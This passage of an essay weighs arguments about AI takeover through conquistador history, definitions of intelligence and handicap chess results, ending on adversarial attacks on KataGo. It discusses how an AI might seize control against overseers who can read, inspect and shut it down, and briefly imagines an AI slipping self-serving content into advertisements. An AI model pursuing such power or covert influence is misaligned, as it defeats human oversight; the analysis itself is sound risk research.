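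He warns that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. His readers brought up disease, which Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493* both treat as a major factor. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the throne. In Mexico, smallpox came after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage but before the final siege.

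Kokotajlo answers that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso had no help from disease. But a country that has just lost nine-tenths of its people is much weaker than a healthy country of the same size, because its commanders are dead, its fields are untended, and the survivors are sick or nursing the sick. Disease could therefore have helped Cortés even though, after such losses, the Aztec empire would still have had hundreds of thousands of people against the few hundred men he landed with. Kokotajlo accepts that, if disease was an important cause, the lesson is the narrower one that a moderate lead in technology and experience, combined with general disorder, can let a tiny group dominate a large region.

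Cortés also depended on local allies. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army. Many of the others, such as the Tlaxcalans, had their own quarrel with the Aztecs. Seen this way, Cortés joined a war between Mexican states and ended up in control, and the Spanish then broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them.

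Kokotajlo welcomes this point. He suggests we imagine a war in which one human faction has AI advisers, instead of a war between humans and robots. The faction with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. In a short talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books had not changed his overall opinion.

One of his readers asked why, if a small advantage is enough, well-armed organizations don't take over weak countries all the time. One possible answer is that a great power might punish them. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor did try to stop him by sending a force twice the size of his. Cortés defeated it and took in the survivors. An AI that openly tried to take over today would face several great powers.

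The Aztecs also had no way to read Cortés's letters, search his ships or kill him remotely before he landed. The people who run an AI have roughly equivalent powers. They can read its messages, inspect the computers it runs on and shut it down, if they suspect it in time. The conquests are good evidence that counting soldiers can be a very misleading way to predict who will win, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI that starts out on computers its opponents control.

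### What people would still hold

Cortés got most of his army from the society he was attacking, and Grace expects that an AI somewhat smarter than a person would also depend on society for most of its power. She argues that an AI twice as smart as anyone alive could at best earn a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, not technology twice as good. Selling its work would usually make more sense than building a private stock of inventions, just as no household tries to build its own computer chips.

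But people would probably own the AI, so the payment for its work would go to them. Grace allows that an AI writing advertisements might slip in something that served its own aims, but this is a slow way to gain power. She also knows of no reason to assume that intelligence wins in the long run. If Charlotte is smarter than David, but David starts out with more money, friends and legal rights, Charlotte will not necessarily end up with more control.

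People would also have AI. Grace points out that an AI would have to outdo people equipped with the latest tools, and those people become more capable as the tools improve. An AI painter would have made pictures far faster than any artist in 2015, but perhaps not much faster than an artist with an image generator in 2022.

An AI acting on its own would still have some advantages. It could keep its final goal in mind at every step, and it could use its abilities without stopping to pick up a tool. Grace compares this to being good at mental arithmetic, which may save someone money on groceries but is little help in a big financial decision, when there is time to find a calculator. She therefore expects these AIs to have their clearest advantage in fast-changing situations, which unfortunately include fights.

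She adds that people have a reason to prefer tools even where the AI is somewhat better. If nobody can tell what an AI's actual goals are, using it is risky, and that risk can outweigh a small advantage in performance. This protects people only if they recognize the risk and will give up some profit to avoid it.

Grace's doubts apply most strongly to the idea of a single genius machine that conquers the world within days of its creation, and less to Karnofsky's scenario, in which 300 million copies could staff 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace accepts that machines could take over the world if they did enough thinking, so the two disagree mostly about whether people would keep their property, their legal rights and the loyalty of their own AI tools while the number of copies grew.

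Defenders of the risk argument have to say how much of an advantage an AI would need, and from what starting position, but they don't have to show that it would have unlimited power. An AI that already runs a large company needs a much smaller advantage than one locked in a laboratory with no money and no allies. Chess players can measure how much skill makes up for a missing queen, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much intelligence makes up for having no army, or for running on computers that belong to the other side.

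Critics also need to show that one of the limits on intelligence blocks every route to control, because pointing out that limits exist is no longer enough to answer the risk argument.

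## Whether the risk claim is true by definition

If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, then a superintelligence would achieve its goals by definition, just as a burglar-proof safe would keep out burglars. But that definition doesn't establish whether a particular bank's safe is burglar-proof, or whether anyone could build one that was. A claim that is true purely because of what its words mean is a tautology. The power premise holds that a large enough lead in intelligence would let machines prevail over human opposition, and critics suspect that it seems certain largely because it is a tautology.

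The charge here is that "intelligence" is defined so broadly that the risk claim follows from the definition. This is nearly the reverse of Kruel's charge. He meant his substitution test to show that the word means too little to explain anything.

Risk writers sometimes come close to making their claim true by definition. Lukas Gloor's essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Gloor chose this definition because the agents with the highest goal-achieving ability, "all things considered", are the most likely to shape the future. If "all things" includes money, armies and friends, it is hard to see how that could be false. *On Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar pattern in older definitions, which treat intelligence as the ability to produce whatever counts as success in reasoning.

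### An average over every environment

Gloor took the definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition deliberately leaves out how the agent achieves its goals. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and they allow that capacities people lack might produce it too. This makes the definition suitable for machines, but it also invites the charge of tautology, because naming an agent's success does little to explain it.

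Their formula is more careful than the sentence:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The terms mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
- *μ* is an environment, meaning a set of probabilities for what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action. In one of their examples, two coins are in the air and the player earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads.
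- *E* contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.
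- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in each would score about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

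A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not guarantee success in any particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds any sensible player will keep saying "Yes", but in the thirteenth round the man shoots players who say it. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and still count the player who was shot as more intelligent.

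The weights also allow a very intelligent agent to lose to humanity. Take an environment in which an agent earns reward only by seizing control of Earth from eight billion people. Nobody knows how long the shortest program for it would be, but suppose it took 1,000 bits. An agent that failed there completely would lose at most 2^(−1,000) from its score, which is a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros. It would be odd for an agent to do so well everywhere else and so badly here, but the formula does not rule it out. A defender who uses Legg and Hutter's formula to define "intelligence" is therefore not making the risk claim true by definition, but still has to argue for the whole power premise.

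The sentence and the formula also differ on money, which counts toward intelligence only under the sentence. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase someone's ability to achieve goals without making that person any more intelligent. A reader replied that the formula gives the right answer, because the money is part of the state of the world and an agent brings only its reasoning to every environment. The reader is right about the formula, but Gloor used the sentence, and so did Patel when he found that he had "basically defined intelligence as power".

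Nobody can calculate a score exactly with the formula, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from it is "not straightforward". Program length also depends on the programming language. If a change of language makes one environment's program 10 bits shorter, that environment's weight is multiplied by 1,024. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless something constrains the choice of language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in decisions, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, with which Legg and Hutter justify their weights. They admit that they don't know whether a human would score much higher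 than some machine learning algorithms.

### Ten bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure for single outcomes. It needs a list of everything that could have happened and the agent's ranking of those outcomes from worst to best. If there are *N* equally likely outcomes, and *n* of them are at least as good for the agent as what actually happened, then the optimization power is

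log₂(*N*/*n*) bits.

Suppose an agent wants ten light switches turned on. The switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings, and only one has them all on. If the agent reaches this setting, its result is in the best 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If it leaves one switch off, 11 settings are at least as good (the one with every switch on and the ten with a single switch off), so its result is in the best 11 in 1,024, which is about 6.5 bits.

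The figure depends on what would have happened without the agent. If each switch had a spring that turned it on nine times out of ten, all ten would be on 35 percent of the time anyway, and the same result would count as only 1.5 bits. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. To put a number on "the AI takes control", someone would have to estimate how likely that outcome would be if nothing were aiming at it.

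Anyone can also cheat by choosing the goal after seeing the outcome. For example, someone could toss a coin 30 times, write down the result, and claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Since there are about a billion possible sequences, the mind would seem to have exerted 30 bits of optimization power.

Yudkowsky answers that a description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of everything that happens. In the coin example it doesn't, because stating what the mind wants takes as many bits as stating the tosses. We use some of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and some to infer its power, and we should believe in the mind only if we can then use those two conclusions to predict the rest, preferably in advance. This is a good rule for keeping the power premise from becoming a tautology, because someone who infers an AI's power from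 its past successes has to use that estimate to predict a success that has not happened yet.

Such a prediction can fail even when the AI does fairly well. One reader noted that chance alone would produce a result as good as 10 bits only once in 1,024 tries, but if any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was at work.

Another reader, presumably the economist Robin Hanson (Yudkowsky's reply calls him "Robin"), wrote that it was not yet clear how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A rich man who has never touched a switch can pay an electrician to turn on all ten. Somebody suggested that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when people buy a phone that clever engineers designed. That description works for phones but fits poorly when a family's wealth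 comes from owning the same coal mine for two centuries.

Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimization power in any one domain. He meant the ability to get good results at many kinds of task with little time, money and material. Because this definition takes into account the resources used, being more intelligent does not imply winning. A general who needs 10,000 men to win where his rival needs 20,000 is the better optimizer, but he will probably lose if he has only 5,000 men and his rival has 20,000.

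### Why opium makes people sleep

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and they applaud. The joke has been the standard example of an empty explanation ever since.

His answer has some content, because it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the late hour or the wine taken with it. But the candidate could know about this power only from having seen people take opium and fall asleep, and he could use it to predict only that people who take opium will fall asleep again.

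In philosophy, a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A disposition can explain an event if people can measure the disposition without waiting for the event, and if the measurement leads to new predictions. For example, pharmacologists can now measure how strongly a new compound activates the opioid receptors on cells in a dish. If it activates them strongly, they can predict before anyone swallows it that it will cause drowsiness and slow the breathing, and that naloxone, which blocks those receptors, will reverse both effects.

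Human intelligence meets this standard reasonably well. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. A person's score on a vocabulary test therefore helps predict how they will do on spatial puzzles months later. Chess ratings are even better predictors, but only of results in chess.

It is less clear that machines have anything like *g*. Calculators and chess programs excel at tasks on which human scores correlate with many other abilities, but they have none of those other abilities. MIRI, replying to Davis in 2015, saw no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as *g* for artificial general intelligence, especially in its early stages. "The AI would win because it is superintelligent" therefore resembles the candidate's answer if winning is the only possible evidence that a system is superintelligent. The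 statement starts to explain something once "superintelligent" refers to results on tests taken beforehand and such tests have correctly predicted the outcomes of other contests.

### What a definition leaves open

Davis objected that Bostrom ties power too closely to intelligence. MIRI granted that the link is "trivial" if "intelligence" means a specific kind of power. It then used the word in roughly that way, for a kind of power that does not depend on an agent's physical strength or on the particular features of its surroundings.

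An agent's control over humanity depends heavily on its surroundings, including who owns the computers and who can cut the electricity. So even in MIRI's usage, only the step from intelligence to a general sort of capability is trivial, and the step from that capability to control needs an argument.

The same thing happens with every definition. Something becomes true by definition, and the uncertainty moves elsewhere.

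| If "intelligence" means … | True by definition | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| high scores on tests of reasoning | A more intelligent system scores higher. | Do high scorers win conflicts with people? |
| high average reward over all environments | A more intelligent system earns more on average. | Does it also do well on Earth, against opposition? |
| getting one's way whatever anyone does | A more intelligent system defeats its opponents. | Can anyone build such a system? |

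Robin Hanson, whose long debate with Yudkowsky features in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, doubted that anyone would find a general recipe for building a superintelligence. In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson made fun of the idea that someone might discover a comprehensive theory of "betterness" and use it to make everything better, including the means of making things better. Nobody expects this, because a better car and a better cup of tea have almost nothing in common. In the discussion that followed, Hanson said that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness. He thought such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

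One of Hanson's readers called the comparison ridiculous, arguing that although no mechanism lies behind every kind of betterness, some mechanisms could well support many kinds of thinking, and improving those would improve all the thinking that relied on them. The reader has a point, since a computer with twice the speed and memory will run almost any program better, whether it plans a route or translates a letter. Another reader added that engineers might not need a theory, since they could try changes to a program one by one and keep the ones that helped. But these replies concern only mental tasks. Hanson's joke still works against anyone who defines intelligence as getting one's way in general, because that also depends on things like allies, electricity and legal rights, which have little in common.

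A system might also be excellent at the tasks people measure and much worse at contested ones. Patel notes that AI is getting smarter through training on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and thinks this kind of ability has little to do with power. He guesses that among humans, extreme power may correlate even less with abstract reasoning than with height. Someone replied by asking whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. The question points to a weakness in Patel's guess, because intelligence could be a strong requirement for power even if presidents and dictators are not the cleverest people alive. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of who is best among professional basketball players, but only because nearly all the short people failed to become professionals. But even if power does require intelligence, it doesn't follow that going far beyond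 the requirement would help much.

How much intelligence would help depends on the contest. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* arranged games by how much room they leave for skill. Intelligence is useless at fair roulette, slightly useful at blackjack and decisive at chess or Go. A conflict between AI and people would have parts that resemble each of these games, and we can't work out the proportions from the meaning of the word "intelligence".

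The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, objects to the claim, which Alexander used in his FAQ, that intelligence is people's only advantage over lions. He remarks that a competent head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion and could only think of the tools it would have liked to have. Human beings got where they are with hands, vocal cords, upright walking and a brain that can absorb culture. Vinding regards all of these, including the brain, as tools, and he attributes the ability to achieve goals to the whole collection. He compares this ability to a country's GDP, which is an informative summary of countless activities, but which nobody expects to explode when it passes some threshold.

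In his reply to Gloor, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power stations would produce no more electricity. People could then start improving their machines, but many already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice.

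Vinding's distinction is sound, but it bears more on timing than on size. He grants that people with an IQ of 200 might develop technology faster, and they could build more engines as well as better ones. One participant in the conversation he was answering thought better tools would widen the gap between the more intelligent side and its competitors. Vinding replied that the competitors would have the better tools too, and that a more advanced society might know more about the dangers of AI. Which effect is larger depends on who controls the tools when the conflict begins.

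Goal-achieving ability is also common. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who says that superhuman intelligences are already all around us in the form of people working together with computers. Intel, for example, designs chips that no individual could, and it uses faster chips to design the next ones. Naam observed in 2010 that Intel had improved itself without becoming far more capable than everyone else, and that its growth, like that of most large technology companies, had slowed. Bostrom could answer that Intel does not surpass people in virtually all domains. But anyone who uses the broad definition has to explain why the next superhuman goal-achiever will be so different from existing ones.

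### From test scores to getting one's way

The tautology does its damage when it joins up with real evidence. Few people would fear AI because of a definition alone, but many know that AI systems have become remarkably good at difficult problems. The argument then goes like this:

1. AI systems do better every year on exams, programming tasks and mathematical problems.
2. So AI systems are becoming more intelligent.
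3. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
4. So AI systems are becoming better at achieving their goals.
5. A system that is good enough at achieving its goals would get its way against human opposition.

Line 4 follows only if lines 2 and 3 use "intelligent" in the same sense, and they don't. The evidence in line 1 supports line 2 only if the word has a narrow sense, such as "good at problems of this kind", but line 3 uses a broad sense that covers every kind of goal. Someone could make the same mistake by arguing that Anna is a good cook because all her cakes are delicious, that a good cook can feed a wedding party of 200, and that Anna therefore can. She might be able to, but her cakes are weak evidence of it.

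An AI proving a difficult theorem is strong evidence for line 1 but much weaker evidence for line 5. If the proof is written so that a computer can check each step, mistakes are found quickly. The problem also stays the same while the AI works on it, and nobody is trying to make the attempt fail. An AI in conflict with people would get slower and less reliable feedback, and its opponents would be changing their defenses.

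Vinding calls this sort of argument a "motte and bailey", after the medieval castle whose defenders could retreat from a pleasant but exposed courtyard, the bailey, to a fortified mound, the motte. When a critic asks whether AI is really becoming more intelligent, someone defending the argument points to the test scores. Once the critic is gone, they go back to using "intelligence" to mean the ability to get whatever one wants. People can do this without noticing because they use the same word for both meanings.

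Critics can also equivocate on "intelligence". Patel's remark that physicists are not running the world concerns the narrow sense of the word, while Bostrom's list of superpowers includes strategy and social manipulation. One of Patel's readers imagined an AI with a great physicist's grasp of abstract ideas and a successful politician's feel for people. Physicists' lack of power is not evidence about such a system. The physics scores of today's AI are not evidence either, unless somebody also measures how well it handles people.

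A mistake in an argument does not make its conclusion false. Test scores would still support line 5 if the narrow and broad abilities reliably occurred together, so defenders of the argument have to show to what extent they do.

### An argument without the word

Defenders can repair the argument by leaving out "intelligence" and naming the abilities they have in mind. MIRI quotes an example from David Chalmers, who does this for the claim that AI would improve itself faster and faster. Chalmers says people may be able to create systems with greater programming ability than their own, and those systems could create others with greater ability still. If programming ability goes along with various specific reasoning abilities, those will "explode" too, unless something gets in the way. MIRI finds this more plausible than Bostrom's version. Another advantage is that it is easier to attack, because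 a critic can accept that programming ability will grow quickly but deny that the other abilities will keep up.

Chalmers's argument is about growth, but the power premise can have the same treatment:

1. AI systems will become better than the best human teams at breaking into guarded computers, persuading wary people and carrying out plans that take months, even when skilled people are trying to stop them.
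2. Some of these systems will start from a certain position, for example with access to one company's computers and no money of their own.
3. From that position, a lead of that size in those abilities is usually enough to take control away from people.

Any of these could be false, so the argument is no longer true by definition. The third line, the power premise, now specifies a particular lead and starting position. Defenders could gather evidence for it by giving systems of different ability the same resources and opponents. If the more capable systems did not win noticeably more often, the premise would be doubtful.

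The repaired argument is longer and less impressive than the original, and defenders might reasonably prefer a rougher version. MIRI defends rough concepts with a story about a Sumerian merchant who lives shortly after the invention of writing. He sees that good ideas lead to better ones and that writing preserves them, so he predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. His concept is too coarse to predict any particular invention, but he has a better idea of the future than neighbors who think nothing will change. But he would be overreaching if he predicted from the knowledge level alone which Sumerian city would conquer the others.

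## What handicap chess shows about skill against resources

A strong chess player can make a game against a weaker one more even by "giving odds", which means starting without one or more of their own pieces. One side then has more skill and the other has more material, and the result shows which counted for more.

### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, the amateur rated about 1100 who had almost no chance against Stockfish 14 on level terms, wanted to know how many pieces the program would have to give up before that changed. The opponent was the strongest setting on the chess site Lichess, which took a second per move and searched to a depth of 22 moves.

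| Stockfish started without … | Games | titotal's wins |
|---|---|---|
| a queen | 10 | 9 |
| two bishops | 4 | 2 |
| a rook | about 50 | 1 |
| a knight | a few | 0 |

Chess players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30 points to titotal's 39, which gave titotal a 30 percent lead. titotal played safely and traded pieces at every opportunity. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, titotal led 27 to 18, a 50 percent lead, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with. titotal lost only one game, after blundering away the queen.

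A rook is nominally worth only a point less than two bishops, but titotal lost about 20 games in a row to Stockfish with an extra rook before managing a draw, and needed about 30 more to win one. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the first part of each game on level terms. By the time the extra rook became useful, Stockfish had usually made up most of the difference. Armies and governments that take months to act may have the same problem against a faster opponent.

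titotal took the experiment as an answer to Robert Miles, who thought the details of a fight with a superior opponent were not worth discussing. By that reasoning, Stockfish should obviously beat an amateur even without its queen, and it didn't. titotal concludes that for any lead in intelligence, there is some shortage of resources too severe to overcome. If people caught a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armies, and it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". People might also defeat it with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

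The numbers are rough. A player whose true win rate is one game in five would still win at least two out of four about 18 percent of the time, so "50 percent without two bishops" could be far off. The difference between the queen and rook results is too large to be luck.

An extra piece is also worth more rating points among stronger players. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who at a rating of about 2400 broke even without a knight against students rated about 1800, which made the knight worth about 600 points. Kaufman guesses that a player rated 1800 could do the same against one rated 1400, but that a player rated 1100 could do it only against one rated 900. Among typical eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident, an extra knight might be worth 50 points. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, who played without a queen.

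A reader pointed out that in strategy video games, the computer often gets extra resources at higher difficulty settings, and good human players beat it anyway. This is compatible with titotal's conclusion, which is only that some disadvantages are too large to overcome. But it shows that the better player can overcome a large disadvantage when the opponent uses its resources badly.

### Training an engine to play from behind

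The experiment had another weakness, which more games would not have fixed. Stockfish was not built to play without a queen. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. That works well in an even game, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses to a perfect opponent. Its method therefore gives little preference to a trap that an amateur would probably fall into.

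*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between playing safely and exploiting an opponent's weakness. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability will neither win nor lose in the long run against anyone, even someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent but lose to anyone who noticed the pattern.

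Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Its developers wanted versions that exploit human mistakes. They first used ordinary networks with a setting called "contempt", which adjusts the program's play for a weaker opponent. Play got worse as they removed more of its pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), a network missing a bishop seemed to "hallucinate" it back onto the board, and so neglected the pawns that the bishop could no longer protect.

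The developers then trained a network on games in which it started without one of its knights and faced a program that imitated strong human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the network won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew two and lost two. With the same handicap, an older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters.

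Changing how the program looks ahead brought a further improvement. Leela explores a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best for whichever side is to move. After a short search, it may rate a trap highly because it has not found the opponent's way out. A longer search finds the way out, and Leela then rejects the trap because its calculation assumes the opponent will find it too.

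Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solves this by letting the program weigh the opponent's replies only briefly. After a fixed number of looks, the program stops updating its estimate of what the opponent will do:

chance of a reply = looks at that reply so far / all looks so far.

The new search still examines its own moves as deeply as before. Suppose Leela is a queen down, and a quiet move would give it a 5 percent chance of winning. A trap would give it a 60 percent chance if the opponent takes the bait, and no chance if the opponent finds the right reply. If 70 of the first 100 looks at the opponent's replies went to taking the bait, the new search values the trap at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, and plays it. An ordinary search would keep looking until nearly all its looks had gone to the right reply, and would then play the quiet move.

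Joshi tested both methods, each playing without a queen, against a fixed opponent. The ordinary search won 35 percent of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25 percent when it examined 20,000. The new method won 58 percent at 800 positions and 82 percent at 20,000. More search therefore helped only when the program had the right model of its opponent. Joshi credits the new method with about 150 extra rating points against people online.

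Leela also avoids trades, for the same reason titotal wanted them. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that avoiding trades is sensible against any opponent, human or not, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than by 5 to 4. Kaufman runs the handicap versions of Leela on his home computers and has published many of their results.

| Leela started without … | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
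|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | won 14 to 2 |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| a queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | lost 20 to 14 |

Nakamura is one of the world's best players at blitz, in which games last a few minutes. In 16 games against Leela, which started without a knight, he won the first and none of the others. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, says that this was much better than usual. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him more than it did. He also drew a match against Leela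 when it played without a queen, at an even shorter time limit.

Titotal was right that some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome, but these results show that such a handicap must be much larger than the experiment suggested. By the end of 2024, Leela without a queen was playing at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit, so a player rated 1100 would have been a heavy underdog. The 90 percent win rate measured how well an amateur does against a program that cannot take advantage of amateurs. Still, no amount of training would let Leela win with only a king, because a king cannot give checkmate by itself.

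This should worry people who think humanity's resources make it safe. In 2023, a reasonable person could have watched the world's strongest engine lose to an amateur after starting without its queen, and concluded that an extra queen was enough to win. To change that, Leela needed a better model of how people make mistakes, not greater strength at ordinary chess. Present AI systems might likewise do badly from a weak position because nobody has trained them for it, and testing them could then make people overconfident.

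### What more time is worth

Leela can win from these positions only if its opponent makes mistakes, since perfect play would beat it every time. So a missing rook hurts its chances less against someone who makes more mistakes, and people make more when they have to hurry.

In the Jerusalem match on November 29, 2025, the human players had plenty of time. Most of them played at real boards, for prize money, while Leela played at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela played 31 games without a rook and achieved a performance rating of 2321, which is the rating of a player who would be expected to get the same score against those opponents. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, again without a rook, Leela had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, for a performance rating of 2909.

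The difference is almost 600 points, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for the gap in quality between blitz and long games in ordinary chess. But the clock doesn't explain all of it, because the opponents were also different. Of the 17 players Leela faced without a rook in Jerusalem, 12 were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. Leela also allows early draws by repetition when its position is bad, because its play is based on opponents strong enough to score 50 percent. Weaker players accept those draws, which lowers Leela's performance rating against them. Its performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417.

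Even with 90 minutes, people had to play extremely well to win. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. Nobody beat Leela in Jerusalem with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. The five winners mostly succeeded by simplifying the position. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games, Leela would be evenly matched with an opponent rated about 2400 when it plays without a rook, and about 2600 when it plays without a knight.

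In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human played without one knight. Each player had three minutes per game at first. After 300 games against strong players, Leela had scored over 86 percent, so Kaufman added one second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day and finished with 20 points to Leela's 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25.

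Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added more than a minute to a typical win. Xiong said that practicing against Leela without a queen, at one minute per player, had helped. People can also learn to exploit the engine if they play enough games.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves little, since players overlook simple things when short of time, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but replied that cheating is harder to detect in them and that strong players are hard to recruit for them with modest prizes. He also admitted that when Leela starts without a queen, a human with a full set of pieces usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

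Whittington's objection is fair to chess players but less reassuring about AI. A chess organizer can give people 90 minutes, whereas an AI attacking a computer network would set the pace as far as it could. Grace expected AIs acting on their own to have their clearest advantage in fast-changing situations, and Leela's results fit this. They also suggest that people can reduce an AI's advantage by slowing things down, for example by requiring a day's delay and a second signature before anyone transfers a large sum or grants access to a sensitive system.

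Simplifying the position also helps the weaker player. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from many handicaps, had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess. They beat Leela after nine or ten tries when it started without its bishops and knights. By the endgame, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. They thought they would probably lose if Leela instead started without its queen and one rook, since it would have two more pieces to create threats with.

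The data from such games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder setting. Many copy Leela's fast pace although they have time to think, and some resign early because they can start another game immediately. But Leela's training used a model of people in general. A version that studied one opponent's past games and learned that person's usual mistakes could be stronger.

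### Superhuman programs with holes in them

A player can be better than everyone else at a game and still misunderstand some positions in it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example that a beginner can judge correctly. White has more pieces, but a wall of pawns and pieces keeps them out, so Black can move the king back and forth forever. Chess players call this a fortress, and it is a draw. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search gets close to the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela does no better on these positions.

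Stockfish is rated more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached, so this blind spot has helped people little. The essay concludes that an AI could likewise defeat humanity without being better at everything. A commenter doubted that the blind spot was very deep. Fortresses are rare, and Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in test games, so they would reject a fix that made the program slightly weaker overall. A weakness can survive because it rarely loses the program a game, and for the same reason it is hard for opponents to exploit.

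In Go, however, people found a weakness that does make a program lose games. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its internal workings. They also kept KataGo fixed, so it could not learn from its losses. Training their program took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

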